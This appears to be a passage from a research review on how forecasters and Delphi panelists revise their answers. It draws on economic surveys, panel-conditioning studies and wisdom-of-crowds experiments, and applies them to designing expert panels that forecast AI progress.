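The inflation coefficient was much higher in the turbulent 1970s, which suggests that inattention is not the main reason average forecasts change slowly. Forecasters have more reason to follow the news in turbulent times, and *Information Rigidity*, which measures how often individual professionals update their information, reports that they are less inattentive during recessions and when markets are volatile. If inattention were the main cause, the 1970s should have been the less sticky period.

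Frydman and Tabor think that the economy was changing in ways nobody could have foreseen. If inflation rises, forecasters raise their numbers by as much as past experience justifies, and inflation then rises again for a new reason, their revisions will all look too small and in the same direction in hindsight, although each was sensible at the time. There may still have been some stickiness in the calm decades that followed. Any random error in the average pushes β down most when genuine revisions are small, as they were then.

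The same problem could arise with AI. If systems beat expectations for five years in a row, the experts' average forecast will keep rising but still be too low each time, whether or not anyone is sticking to an old answer. A panel that asked forty questions during those years would find this pattern in all forty, but the results would share a cause and would be weak evidence of what the same experts would do in a slower period.

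### How often forecasters leave a number alone

In *Inattentive professional forecasters*, Andrade and Le Bihan (2013) found that members of the European Central Bank's panel do not systematically update their forecasts when new information arrives, and that they disagree with one another even when they do update. In the 2010 version of the paper, they estimated that about 20% of the forecasters were inattentive to the new information released each quarter.

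If a random fifth of a panel skipped each update and everyone else adjusted fully, the average would have a *k* of 0.8 and a β of 0.25. The β for US inflation is 1.2, so skipped updates at the European rate could explain only a small part of it. If skipped updates alone produced a β of 1.2, forecasters would refresh their information every six or seven months, but *Information Rigidity* puts the interval at two to three months.

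Members of the American panel rarely repeat a forecast exactly. In the data that Bordalo and colleagues used, an average of 5% of forecasters per quarter left their forecast of inflation over the year unchanged, and 18% did so for unemployment. The inflation figure is low partly because yearly inflation depends on the price level at the start of the year, which changes from an estimate to a published figure between the two surveys. A forecaster's number can therefore change even if she has done little new thinking.

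According to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, professionals leave their inflation forecasts unchanged in 58% of months, even though new data come out every month. When they do revise, they often change their forecasts by more than the latest data would justify.

Such a large move may just be catching up. Suppose a forecaster's belief rises by 0.1 points a month, and she thinks a change that small isn't worth entering. After three months, she raises her published forecast by 0.3. That is three times what the latest month's news warrants, but her new forecast matches her belief, so outcomes won't systematically fall short of it. Such delays can't explain the negative individual coefficients that Bordalo and colleagues found, but they do mean that anyone running a monthly AI panel should expect many repeated answers from people who are following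 the subject closely.

In the Barcelona figures, banks and consulting companies also revised their forecasts more often and by larger amounts than academic and research institutions. If industry experts on an AI panel revised more than academics after some event, the organisers would need to check whether the two groups also differed in quieter months before they could attribute the difference to the event.

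### Small steps and accuracy

Economic panels provide a lot of evidence about how far people move, but geopolitical tournaments are better evidence of which habits go with good forecasting. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) followed 515 volunteers over 481 questions between 2011 and 2015. Half of the questions stayed open for 81 days or less. The volunteers could not see one another's forecasts and could change their own at any time. On average they made an initial forecast and one revision per question, and the revisions averaged 20 percentage points. About a fifth of the time, they re-entered their existing forecast.

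For each person, the researchers measured these habits on a random half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of a probability forecast. It runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. People who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.29, while those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.43. Re-entering an old number was associated with slightly worse accuracy, but the relationship was weak and lost statistical significance in several checks.

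People who revised often were no more accurate than others at the start, but they improved as the questions went on. They logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. People who made small revisions were more accurate from their first answer, so they had less to correct. They scored higher on tests of reasoning but did not seem to work any harder.

Poor forecasters could not have become good ones just by making smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making the revisions 20 to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%, so by this measure the typical volunteer had revised their forecasts slightly too little.

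Yet the same forecasts moved too much on average, according to Augenblick and Rabin's movement test. Poor first answers would help explain both results. Someone who starts at 80% when 30% would be sensible, and then goes to 40%, has moved a great deal without much new evidence and still hasn't moved far enough. An AI panel's first wave on an unfamiliar question may contain many such answers, in which case some of the changes in the second wave will be corrections to them.

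The link between small revisions and accuracy is partly causal. Volunteers randomly assigned to about an hour of training made 12% smaller revisions and forecast more accurately. Among other things, the training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, which probably improved their first answers. It did not tell them to make smaller revisions.

These findings apply only partly to AI panels. The volunteers chose when to revisit a question, so when they entered the same number again, they did so deliberately. If a panel requires an answer in every wave, some people will repeat their numbers only because they have to answer. The volunteers' questions also resolved soon enough to show who was accurate. Forecasts about 2050 can't yet be checked, so a small revision could follow either an excellent first answer or a bad one that nobody has corrected.

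It can even be hard to tell whether one panelist sticks to earlier forecasts more than another. In the tournament, people answered 113 questions on average, and the size of their revisions on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.79 with the size on the other half. But long-range panels provide much less data on each person. Clements looked at American forecasters' estimates of GDP growth over the next ten years, and about half of the forecasters seemed to believe that economic shocks have no permanent effect. He then created imaginary forecasters who took part in the same surveys, and gave them revisions drawn at random from those that real forecasters had made at the time. On the ten-year forecasts, the imaginary forecasters differed from one another about as much as the real ones did, so the apparent differences of opinion could have been due to chance. Researchers could run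 the same test on an AI panel before labelling some of its members stubborn.

### Why a forecast stays put

A repeated forecast doesn't show why the panelist repeated it. Suppose an AI system passes a hard test between two waves, and a panelist says 30% both times. She may not have heard about the result, or she may have heard but found it easier to enter her old number than to think the question through again. She may now privately believe 45% but not want to appear changeable. Or she may have considered the result carefully and decided that it proves little.

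Organisers could separate conviction from the other three by asking the panelist in the first wave what she would forecast if a system passed the test. If her answer is 30%, repeating 30% later is what she said she would do. If it is 45% and she later moves from 30% to 35%, she has closed a third of the gap. Her *k* is then one third by her own standard, so nobody else has to decide how important the test was. Other news will usually have arrived between the two forecasts, and people may be bad at predicting their own reactions, so the organisers would need many such questions, including some about tests that AI systems went on to fail.

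A panelist's stated uncertainty provides another check on whether she moves too little. Manzan's *Are Professional Forecasters Bayesian?* uses a standard model in which a rational forecaster's new estimate is a weighted average of her old one and the new evidence. If all the uncertainty follows bell curves, the correct weight on the old estimate is her new variance divided by her old variance. For example, if the standard deviation of her forecast falls from 1 point to 0.8, the weight is 0.64, and she should move 36% of the way toward what the new evidence indicates. Confidence in an old estimate is a good reason to move less, but if she moves only 5% of the way while reporting that drop in uncertainty, her stated confidence doesn't explain why she stayed so close to her old answer.

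When Manzan applied this to the SPF, the weights were often above 1, which should be impossible. Forecasters frequently reported more uncertainty about a year's growth or inflation than they had a quarter earlier, especially when new data were far from what they had expected. They weren't necessarily irrational, since a surprise can reasonably make someone doubt their understanding of the economy. But the simple formula is least dependable after a shock, when the organisers of an AI panel would most want to use it.

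Inattention is easier to test for. The organisers could ask whether any AI system has passed the test, and give a random half of the panel a short summary of recent results before the forecasting questions. If people who read the summary change their forecasts more, the others were missing information. To test for lack of effort, the organisers could give randomly chosen panelists fewer questions or a larger reward for accuracy. Completion times might help too. A repeated answer by itself is a poor sign of laziness, because the volunteers in the tournament who most often re-entered their old numbers also logged in more than others.

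A wish to look consistent is the hardest of the four to detect, because the panelist's real belief is hidden. Clements and colleagues suggest that anonymity may discourage strategic answers in the American and European panels, but an anonymous forecaster may still want to see herself as consistent. Researchers can recruit new panelists with similar backgrounds and ask both groups the same question. The newcomers have no earlier answer to defend. If the long-standing members matched similar outsiders in the first wave but now lag behind the newcomers, something about having answered before is probably holding them back. Experiments that show some people their earlier answers and hide them from others test this more directly.

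The spacing of waves may also help tell these explanations apart. If panelists update slowly because they take time to catch up with the news, their progress should depend on how much time has passed. A *k* of 0.45 per quarter then corresponds to about 0.18 per month and 0.91 per year, so an annual survey would miss most of the delay. If panelists hold back each time they answer, their progress should depend on the number of waves instead. With a *k* of 0.5 per wave, a group surveyed monthly would close 87.5% of a gap in three months, while a group surveyed only at the end would close 50%. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning panelists to the two schedules, although frequent questions might also prompt the monthly group to read more about AI.

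## Does being asked before, or shown one's earlier answer, change the next answer?

Organisers who send a panel a second questionnaire must decide whether to show each panelist her first answer. Seeing it may keep her close to her old forecast, but without it she may give a different number only because she has forgotten the old one. Either way, having answered once may lead her to read more about the subject or make her better at filling in the form, both of which could change her next answer.

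### Reminders and false stability

Dependent interviewing means reminding people of their previous answer before asking about their situation now. Most long-running panel studies use some version of it. In an example from *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015), the interviewer mentions that the respondent was working as a pharmacist last time and asks whether this is still the case. If the interviewer just asked for her occupation again, she might describe the same job in different words, and the data would show a career change that never happened. But she may also agree with a reminder that is out of date or was wrong to begin with.

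The same tradeoff applies to forecasts. Suppose a panelist thinks a milestone has a 30% chance of happening, but misreads the question and enters 40%. If the organisers hide her old answer, she will probably enter 30% next time, and they will record a ten-point fall although her belief hasn't changed. If they show it to her, she may notice the mistake. But she may also assume 40% was her considered view and repeat it, which avoids recording a false change but makes both answers wrong.

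*Dependent interviewing* (2021) reports that reminding people of their earlier answers made random errors less likely but had no significant effect on systematic ones. That may be because people who got no reminder already repeated their own errors so often that a reminder could hardly make them do so more.

A processing mistake in a German household panel allowed Eggs and Jäckle to see how readily people accept a false reminder. Interviewers told 393 heads of household that they had been receiving a welfare benefit at the time of the previous interview, when they had actually said that the payments had ended. The interviewers then asked how long the payments had continued, so anyone who knew better had to contradict them. About 70% didn't contradict them. Some of these people had misreported the first time, so the reminder happened to be right. But according to official records, it was false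 for 280 households, and 64% of those accepted it.

Difficulty remembering seems to have mattered much more than laziness in whether people accepted the false reminder. Among people whose benefit had stopped one to three months before the earlier interview, 80% accepted it, compared with 48% of those whose benefit had stopped at least 14 months before that interview. People who showed little interest in the interview, or who gave rounded or "don't know" answers elsewhere, were not significantly more likely to accept the reminder.

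A forecast from last year is probably harder to remember than a welfare payment, and no official record shows what a panelist believed. So she may well not notice that the earlier figure on her screen was a mistake. But accepting a false statement about the past doesn't necessarily distort an answer about the present. Only 12% of the people who accepted the false reminder then misreported whether they were currently receiving the benefit, compared with 1% of those who rejected it. Most people know whether they are on welfare. A panelist's current view of AI in 2040 is much vaguer, so the old number can influence it more easily.

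### A randomised trial with experts

In *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, Meijering and Tobi (2018) tested how reminding experts of their earlier ratings affects them. They ran the trial inside a working Delphi study, described by Meijering (2016) in *Probing the Power of Apollo*, that asked which components experts consider most relevant to defining and measuring urban sustainability. After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned the experts to receive feedback with or without their own initial ratings.

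The experts who didn't see their own earlier ratings changed their answers on a larger share of the items than those who did, and they seemed to move further toward the group's response. But agreement among the experts rose by a similar amount in both conditions.

The trial shows that displaying experts' earlier ratings affects how often they change their answers, so two Delphi studies may report different amounts of opinion change only because one displays those ratings and the other doesn't. Seeing an old rating may anchor people. But experts who can't see their old ratings may also change them by accident, and a worked example below shows how accidental changes can look like movement toward the group.

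### What practice does to consumers

Panel conditioning is a change in a person's answers caused by taking part in earlier waves. Some of the largest effects on record come from surveys about inflation. Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, found that repeat participants generally expected lower inflation than newcomers and were less uncertain about it.

Kim and Binder used the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's monthly consumer survey, in which a person can take part up to twelve times. On average, people lowered their forecast of inflation over the coming year by 1.2 percentage points after the first interview, and by the twelfth it was 2.6 points below its starting level. Their uncertainty fell by 34%. The researchers included only people who completed all twelve interviews, so departures can't explain the fall, and they allowed for changes that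 affected everyone in the same period. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, newcomers expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while people who had taken part before expected 2.4%.

*Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area* (Gautier and Montornès, 2025) analyses more than 950,000 responses to a similar survey in the euro area. It estimates that a year of participation lowers inflation forecasts by about 2 points. Experienced respondents also expected lower unemployment and higher growth. A fixed panel of households could therefore appear to become more optimistic about the economy in its first year without any good news.

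Kim and Binder think the questions prompt people to pay attention to inflation between interviews. Consumers usually expect too much inflation, so those who learn more about it lower their forecasts. In 2021, when inflation was rising sharply, people answering the University of Michigan's consumer survey for the second time instead gave higher forecasts than newcomers. A habit of giving lower answers with practice wouldn't explain that. Mitchell, Shiroff and Braitsch found in *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024) that the average point forecast of experienced households was as accurate as that of professional forecasters.

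But some of the effect may not come from learning about the economy. Kim and Binder acknowledge that people's beliefs might stay the same while they get better at expressing them. Gautier and Montornès attribute only about half of the European effect to better forecasting, and suspect that fatigue contributes to the rest. With practice, people were more likely to answer that prices would stay the same, and they spread their probabilities over fewer ranges, both of which save effort.

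How the data should be used depends on which explanation is right. If people are learning, veterans become less like the public they were chosen to represent. If they are expressing the same beliefs more accurately, their later answers are a better guide to public opinion than their earlier ones, and if they are tired, the later answers are a worse guide.

### Would experts change in the same way?

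Experts already follow their subject, so they should learn less from being surveyed. The consumer surveys support this. People who were fairly certain about inflation at their first interview changed their forecasts little afterwards, and the effects on forecasts of people's own income were small in America and not significant in Europe. Executives at American firms are closer to an expert panel, and after six months their inflation forecasts had fallen by only 0.20 to 0.33 points, compared with about 2.2 points for consumers. However, the executives answered quarterly instead of monthly, and longer gaps tend to weaken the effect. In the Michigan survey, where people answer twice, six months apart, the average difference is 0.3 points.

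NORC, an American survey organisation, found at most minor conditioning in its own general-purpose panel, and thought that any effect was probably limited to situations such as asking the same questions repeatedly. AI forecasting panels do this, so the result is only limited reassurance for them.

The closest evidence on professional forecasters comes from *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?* (Clements, 2021), which compares newcomers to the American SPF with established members between 1991 and 2014. First-time forecasters were no less accurate in their point forecasts of growth or inflation, and any difference in bias was small. But they tended to report more uncertainty when assigning probabilities to a set of ranges. In fourth-quarter surveys, the variance they gave for inflation was about 50% higher than usual. When Clements assumed that newcomers take several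 surveys to learn, their point forecasts of inflation were also less accurate. Only 1.4 people joined per survey on average, so the study could easily have missed modest effects, and newcomers may differ from veterans in ways unrelated to practice.

An AI expert's knowledge is also uneven. A machine learning researcher forecasting a benchmark score is much like a consumer forecasting her own income. If the next question is about electricity demand or the share of office workers who use AI, she may know little more than other educated people, and being asked may prompt her to look it up. Conditioning should therefore be strongest on questions outside panelists' own fields. If AI experts resemble the economists, it should also be stronger for probability distributions than for single numbers. When a panel's stated uncertainty narrows over the first few waves, the panelists may just be getting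 used to the format.

A fixed panel is more exposed to this problem than the consumer surveys. In the New York survey, about 150 of the roughly 1,300 people are new each month, so the mix of beginners and veterans stays about the same and much of the effect cancels when analysts compare two months. Some of it remains because veterans and beginners react differently to news. While oil prices halved between July 2014 and February 2015, newcomers' forecasts responded about 50% more strongly to the price of petrol than those of the most experienced respondents. If everyone joins an AI panel in the same month, they all gain experience together, and the whole effect of practice appears as a trend in the aggregate forecast. Kim and Binder suggest leaving more time between waves, or recruiting extra newcomers each time and inviting only some of them back. The second option would give an AI panel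 a new comparison group in every wave.

### The same question with no news

The test-retest correlation measures how consistently people answer the same question twice. It is 1 if the two sets of answers line up perfectly and 0 if the first set doesn't help predict the second. When members of a Dutch household panel estimated their chances of living to various ages in two surveys in the same month, the correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7. Rounding could explain much of the inconsistency.

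Suppose a large AI panel answers a question twice within a week, when there has been no news, and the test-retest correlation is 0.7. The mean is 40% both times, and the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If nobody's belief has changed and the errors are independent, then on average

*second answer = 40 + 0.7 × (first answer − 40)*

Someone who first said 70% will say 61% on average when asked again, and someone who first said 10% will say 19%. This is regression to the mean. Moderate beliefs are more common than extreme ones, so among people who answer 70%, more have overstated a lower belief than understated a higher one. When they answer again, their errors are equally likely to go in either direction.

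| Panelists, grouped by first answer | First mean | Second mean | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 61 | 54.7 | −6.3 |
| Middle three fifths | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Lowest fifth | 19 | 25.3 | +6.3 |
| Whole panel | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Nobody in these results has changed their mind, although 39% of the panel gave a second answer more than ten points away from their first. Someone who grouped people by their first answers could wrongly conclude that the experts who had expected the fastest progress were having doubts while the sceptics were being persuaded. Grouping people by their second answers reveals the mistake, because the highest fifth then appears to have risen from 54.7% to 61%, as if the panel were becoming more extreme.

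The spread of the whole panel also helps show whether panelists are really moving toward one another, because it would usually shrink if they were. In the invented panel, the spread is still 15 points in the second wave, because as some people leave the extremes, others take their place. Counting how many people moved toward the group can be misleading. About 63% of changes are in the direction of the mean, but some overshoot it and end up further away on the other side, so only half of the answers end up nearer to the mean than they began.

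*Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* reports on 1,846 pairs of answers that panelists gave before and after seeing the group's ratings and discussing them. Panelists changed 47% of the answers, moving 28% toward the group's median and 19% away from it, so about 60% of the changes were toward the median. If the study classified changes by direction, random error alone could produce a similar figure.

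Random error might also explain Meijering and Tobi's results. Experts who couldn't see their old ratings would change more of them by accident, and those who had started far from the group would tend to move closer to it, but agreement wouldn't rise any faster. Agreement didn't rise more among experts who got no reminder, although a small difference could have gone undetected. It should have risen more if the reminders had mainly kept experts from moving toward the group.

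An expert panel on AI can allow for regression to the mean if it knows its test-retest correlation. Suppose the people who first said 70% give an average of 55% a year later, while the panel's mean stays at 40%. Random error would lower their average to 61%, which accounts for nine of the fifteen points, and the other six need another explanation. The correction works only for groups, because individuals' second answers would still vary around 61% with a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. A retest after an hour may hide the error, because people may remember their first answers and repeat them. After three months, some of the differences may be real changes of mind.

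### An experiment for an AI panel

The organisers of an AI panel could measure the effect of reminders by showing a random half of the members their own earlier answers. The rest of the questionnaire, including any summary of the group's answers, would have to be the same for both halves. After the other half had submitted their new forecasts, the organisers could show them their old ones and ask whether any difference was a change of mind or a slip. They should keep both the original reply and any correction.

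If reminders only prevent accidental changes, the average revision should be about the same in both halves, but individual revisions should vary less among the people who saw their old answers. If reminders anchor people, the average revisions should differ on questions affected by important news. For example, if the mean forecast rises by eight points without reminders and by four with them, the reminders have halved the movement. This comparison wouldn't prove that eight points was the right response to the news, and it could understate the anchoring, since some people will remember their old forecasts anyway.

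Revisions in the invented panel have a standard deviation of 11.6 points. With 132 people in each half, the organisers would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a four-point difference between the halves on one question. They could detect smaller differences by pooling many questions, and could randomise the reminders separately for each question so that every panelist saw reminders on some questions and not on others. Comparing the panelists who saw no reminder with similar new recruits would also test for panel conditioning.

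## What happens when panelists are shown the group's answers?

After Delphi panelists see a summary of the group's answers, their own answers nearly always move closer together, and organisers often report this as growing agreement. In experiments on questions with known answers, the group's median also tends to get more accurate, but accuracy improves much less than the range of answers narrows.

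### One question over three rounds

Suppose nine experts forecast the year AI will pass some milestone. The organisers follow the procedure from Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967). After each round, they tell everyone the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. From the second round on, they also ask anyone whose answer is far from the median to explain why, and send a summary to the whole panel.

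| Round | Answers | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028, 2030, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2038, 2042, 2050, 2080 | 2035 | 2031 to 2042 |
| 2 | 2030, 2031, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2042, 2055 | 2035 | 2031 to 2040 |
| 3 | 2030, 2031, 2031, 2036, 2037, 2037, 2040, 2042, 2050 | 2037 | 2031 to 2040 |

In the second round of this example, six of the nine panelists move toward the median. The gap between the earliest and latest answers falls from 52 years to 25, but the median stays at 2035 because nobody has crossed it and the person at 2035 hasn't moved. The panelist who now says 2055 then explains that a regulator would have to approve the system first, which could take years. Two panelists had overlooked this, and they change their answers from 2033 and 2035 to 2036 and 2037. The median moves to 2037, but the middle half of the answers is as wide as before, even though the panel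 learns more in this round than in any other.

Khodyakov and colleagues explain that organisers may stop when answers are stable, when the panel reaches a consensus, or after a set number of rounds. The choice can affect the result. If the organisers of the invented panel had stopped as soon as the median stayed the same, they would have finished after round two and never heard about the regulator. Dalkey reports that most of the convergence in RAND's exercises came between the first two rounds, so a panel can look settled before anyone has had time to discuss reasons.

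Consensus rules can mislead. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of panelists who agree. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* reports a real item on which 67% of panelists agreed or strongly agreed in the first round, 70% in the second and 83% in the third, so a 75% threshold would have produced a consensus in round three. A third of the panel disagreed at first. By the end nobody did, but 17% chose "no opinion", which nobody had chosen before. Some of the dissenters may have been partly persuaded, or they may have lost interest in arguing. The percentages fit a panel of 12 people, then 10, then 12, so absences may also have affected the middle round. If dissenters leave for good, the final round will overstate the consensus,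 as Gargon, Crew and colleagues warn in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*.

### Delphi against a plain average

The first Delphi experiment brought the panelists' answers much closer together, but it couldn't show whether they had become more accurate, because no war took place to test them. According to heise online, the seven experts whom Dalkey and Helmer asked about Soviet bombing were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Dalkey recalls that the exercise also produced the outline of a model of strategic bombing, which researchers later developed in detail.

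RAND tested accuracy with almanac questions. In the 1968 experiments with students, Dalkey compared the group's median before and after feedback on 220 questions. After feedback, the median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80. Feedback helped more often than it hurt, but a single survey would have been at least as accurate on 60% of the questions. The improvements were also small on average, partly because many of the first medians were already good. When a group starts very close to the truth, almost any change makes its answer worse.

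In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed later experiments. In 12 studies, Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of answers from people who hadn't interacted; it was less accurate in two and tied in two. It also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured ways of combining opinions. These counts show which method did better but not by how much, and they give an experiment with three small groups the same weight as one with thirty.

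Forecasts may behave much like answers to almanac questions. Dalkey mentions a study in which graduate students predicted 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13, and forecasts by students who used whatever methods they liked were more accurate for two. But this comparison was not with a plain average, and the predictions were short-range.

RAND also published a much harsher review, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and lacked scientific validation, and that researchers should replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. Good experiments have remained scarce, partly because each panel produces only one group answer per question. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculate that a fair comparison of five-person and nine-person panels would need 60 of each,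 or 840 people.

### Converging without seeing the group

Dalkey thought Delphi answers converged for three reasons: social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information passing between panelists. One early experiment separated rethinking from the other two. A group of 23 people answered 20 almanac questions, saw the usual feedback and answered again. A control group of 11 reconsidered their answers without seeing the group's answers or being reminded of their own. The two groups converged by about the same amount on all but two questions, and the control group's second answers were just as accurate.

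Random error of constant size wouldn't explain this, because it would leave the spread of the whole group unchanged. The second answers must have been less scattered, perhaps because people noticed that their wildest guesses made no sense. Feedback did affect where the answers ended up. In the group that saw it, the middle half of the second answers lay inside the middle half of the first on all 20 questions, compared with only 13 in the control group. The comparison is rough because the control group had 11 people, but it means an AI panel can't attribute all of its convergence to feedback unless some members answer again without any.

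Panelists' explanations also suggest that rethinking matters. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, studied three surveys in which patients and health professionals rated which outcomes trials of cancer treatments should measure. When participants changed a score, a pop-up box asked why, and they gave 2,298 reasons. Of the reasons the researchers could classify, 23% mentioned time to reflect and 21% mentioned "vicarious thinking", an attempt to see an outcome's importance from someone else's point of view. Most of the vicarious thinking reasons (14% of all classified reasons) referred to other participants' scores. Only 3% of classified reasons mentioned an earlier mistake or a new understanding of the question.

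People may not notice that a majority has influenced them, and it is more flattering to say they reconsidered than that they gave in. Many also gave no explanation. In the largest survey, only 29% of those eligible gave one. Professionals mentioned vicarious thinking in about 26% of their classified reasons and patients in about 9%. This may reflect a real difference in influence or only a difference in how the two groups explain themselves.

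Ratings of importance also differ from forecasts in what justifies changing them. If a surgeon learns that patients care a lot about fatigue, she has a good reason to rate it as more important. But an AI researcher who learns that her colleagues expect a milestone in 2032 has a good reason to move her forecast toward theirs only if she thinks they know something about it.

### The pull of a majority

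In the 1968 experiments, the further a student's first answer was from the group's median, the more likely she was to change it. Dalkey also noticed that many students moved exactly to the nearest quartile, the edge of the middle half of the answers. It's hard to see what evidence would lead so many people to stop there. They may have wanted to look reasonable while changing their answers as little as possible, and so chose the nearest answer that still counted as normal.

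*Judgment Change During Delphi-like Procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) found that majorities drew minorities toward their answers even when those answers were wrong, whichever type of feedback people received. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern among people forecasting Australian rules football. The forecasters' changes depended more on what the majority thought than on who had expertise. The spread of answers can also narrow because panelists conform to the group, with little real rise in agreement. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a summary of Rowe and Wright's review, describes one such study.

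Anonymity stops a senior figure from dominating, but it also hides who knows most about the question, while the size of the majority remains visible. Panelists may look for other signs of expertise, such as confidence, but Bolger and Wright warn in *Improving the Delphi process* that confidence may signal status instead. In RAND's early exercises, Dalkey found no significant relationship in general between people's ratings of their own competence and their individual accuracy, though groups made up of the more confident people did slightly better.

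A consensus threshold can increase conformity. Schifano and Niederberger describe work by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move toward the group when the feedback showed that over 75% agreed. Below that level, some seemed to answer against the group deliberately, perhaps to prevent a consensus. If the same thing happened on an AI panel, the published threshold would affect the forecasts even though it isn't evidence about AI.

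### Changing the feedback

Researchers can test how feedback affects panelists by randomly assigning them to see different versions of it. Schifano and Niederberger report that Brookes and colleagues did this in health Delphi studies with several kinds of participant. The groups agreed with one another more when participants saw other groups' scores as well as their own group's than when they saw only their own group's. MacLennan and colleagues ran a similar trial in one of the three cancer surveys but could not confirm the effect. Patients and professionals largely agreed from the start, so they had less room to converge. Given these results, it is worth recording whether industry researchers on an AI panel saw a summary of everyone's forecasts or only of other industry researchers' forecasts.

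Sharing reasons as well as numbers did not improve accuracy in a RAND experiment with a control group, in which Dalkey asked people far from the median for their reasons and circulated a summary. In another exercise, which had no control group for this, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after panelists began to exchange reasons. The panelists were students guessing at almanac facts in short sessions, so they may not have had much useful information to share. Facts can persuade people in a way that a median can't, so exchanging reasons might help more when panelists are experts with specialised knowledge and more time. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave its participants months to debate.

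Timing may also affect how people use feedback. In a classic Delphi, panelists see the results only after a round closes. In a real-time Delphi, they see the group's current results as soon as they answer and can return to change their own. Schifano and Niederberger found no evidence that the two formats produce significantly different overall results. However, a comparison by Quirke and colleagues suggests that people in a real-time Delphi change their answers less often, and are more likely to move toward the group's mean when they do. A waiting period gives people time to rethink, which can move their answers in any direction. People who answer again immediately have had little to consider besides the group's answer. The gaps between rounds in the cancer surveys ranged from 4 to 19 weeks, and patients in the survey with the longest gap mentioned time to reflect most often, but the surveys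 differed in many other ways.

### People also discount advice

Panelists may follow a group for poor reasons and still give its answers too little weight. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger had people estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best final answer is halfway between their estimates. Participants stayed closer to their own estimates. In experiments of this kind, people commonly move about 30% of the way toward the adviser's estimate. People know the reasons for their own estimates but usually not the adviser's reasons, so their own estimates can seem better founded.

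Bolger and colleagues found people even more reluctant to change their answers. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future, then showed them between 6 and 18 other people's answers with reasons. Each time, two thirds of these answers disagreed with the participant's own. Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. If everyone were right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a participant who saw 12 people disagree with her and 6 agree should conclude that there was an 88% chance she was wrong.

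That figure counts only switches between "yes" and "no". Participants could also revise their confidence, but the figure leaves out someone who went from 80% confident in "yes" to 55%. Participants saw a majority against them whether they were right or wrong, so the majority was useless as evidence, and it's unsurprising that accuracy didn't improve overall.

People in the experiment switched from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Since more of them started out right, those who were wrong must have been more likely to switch. For example, if 65 people start out right and 35 wrong, and five in each group switch, accuracy stays the same, but 14% of those who were wrong have switched, compared with 8% of those who were right.

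Dalkey thought that his groups converged too much, while research on advice suggests that individuals move too little. Both can be true because they use different standards. Suppose ten panelists make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If everyone moves 30% of the way toward the group's mean, the typical error of an individual answer falls from 10 points to about 7.4. Moving all the way would reduce it to about 3.2, so each person has moved too little to make her own answer as accurate as possible. But the group's mean is unchanged, and its typical error is still about 3.2, even though the spread of the answers has fallen by 30%.

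### Lorenz and Becker

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues observed this pattern in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime five times in a row. Depending on the question, participants saw no feedback, the group's average, or everyone's individual estimates. With feedback, the spread of the estimates fell substantially and participants became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

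The individual estimates can improve even when the group does not, because for any set of answers

*average squared error of individuals = squared error of the mean + variance of the answers*

If the variance of the answers falls and their mean doesn't change, individual answers get closer to the truth on average, so a participant may be right to feel more confident in her second answer. But someone who uses only the group's mean gains nothing, and the narrower spread makes that mean look more certain than it is.

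Becker, Brackbill and Centola got a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They asked more than a thousand people online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. In some networks, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw their contacts' average answer. The average estimate in these networks became more accurate after feedback. In other networks, one central person had far more influence than anyone else, and the average moved toward that person's answer, which helped only if that answer lay in the direction of the true value.

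The people with better first answers tended to revise them less, which can pull the group's mean toward the truth. Suppose the true value is 60 and four people answer 20, 30, 50 and 60, for a mean of 40. If the first two then change their answers to 40 and the others keep theirs, the mean rises to 47.5.

| Who moves halfway to the mean | New answers | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30, 35, 45, 50 | 40 |
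| The two people furthest from the truth | 30, 35, 50, 60 | 43.75 |
| The two people closest to the truth | 20, 30, 45, 50 | 36.25 |

The spread falls in all three cases, but the mean improves only when the people with better answers keep them. This also fits the RAND experiments, in which students who kept their first answers had tended to be more accurate.

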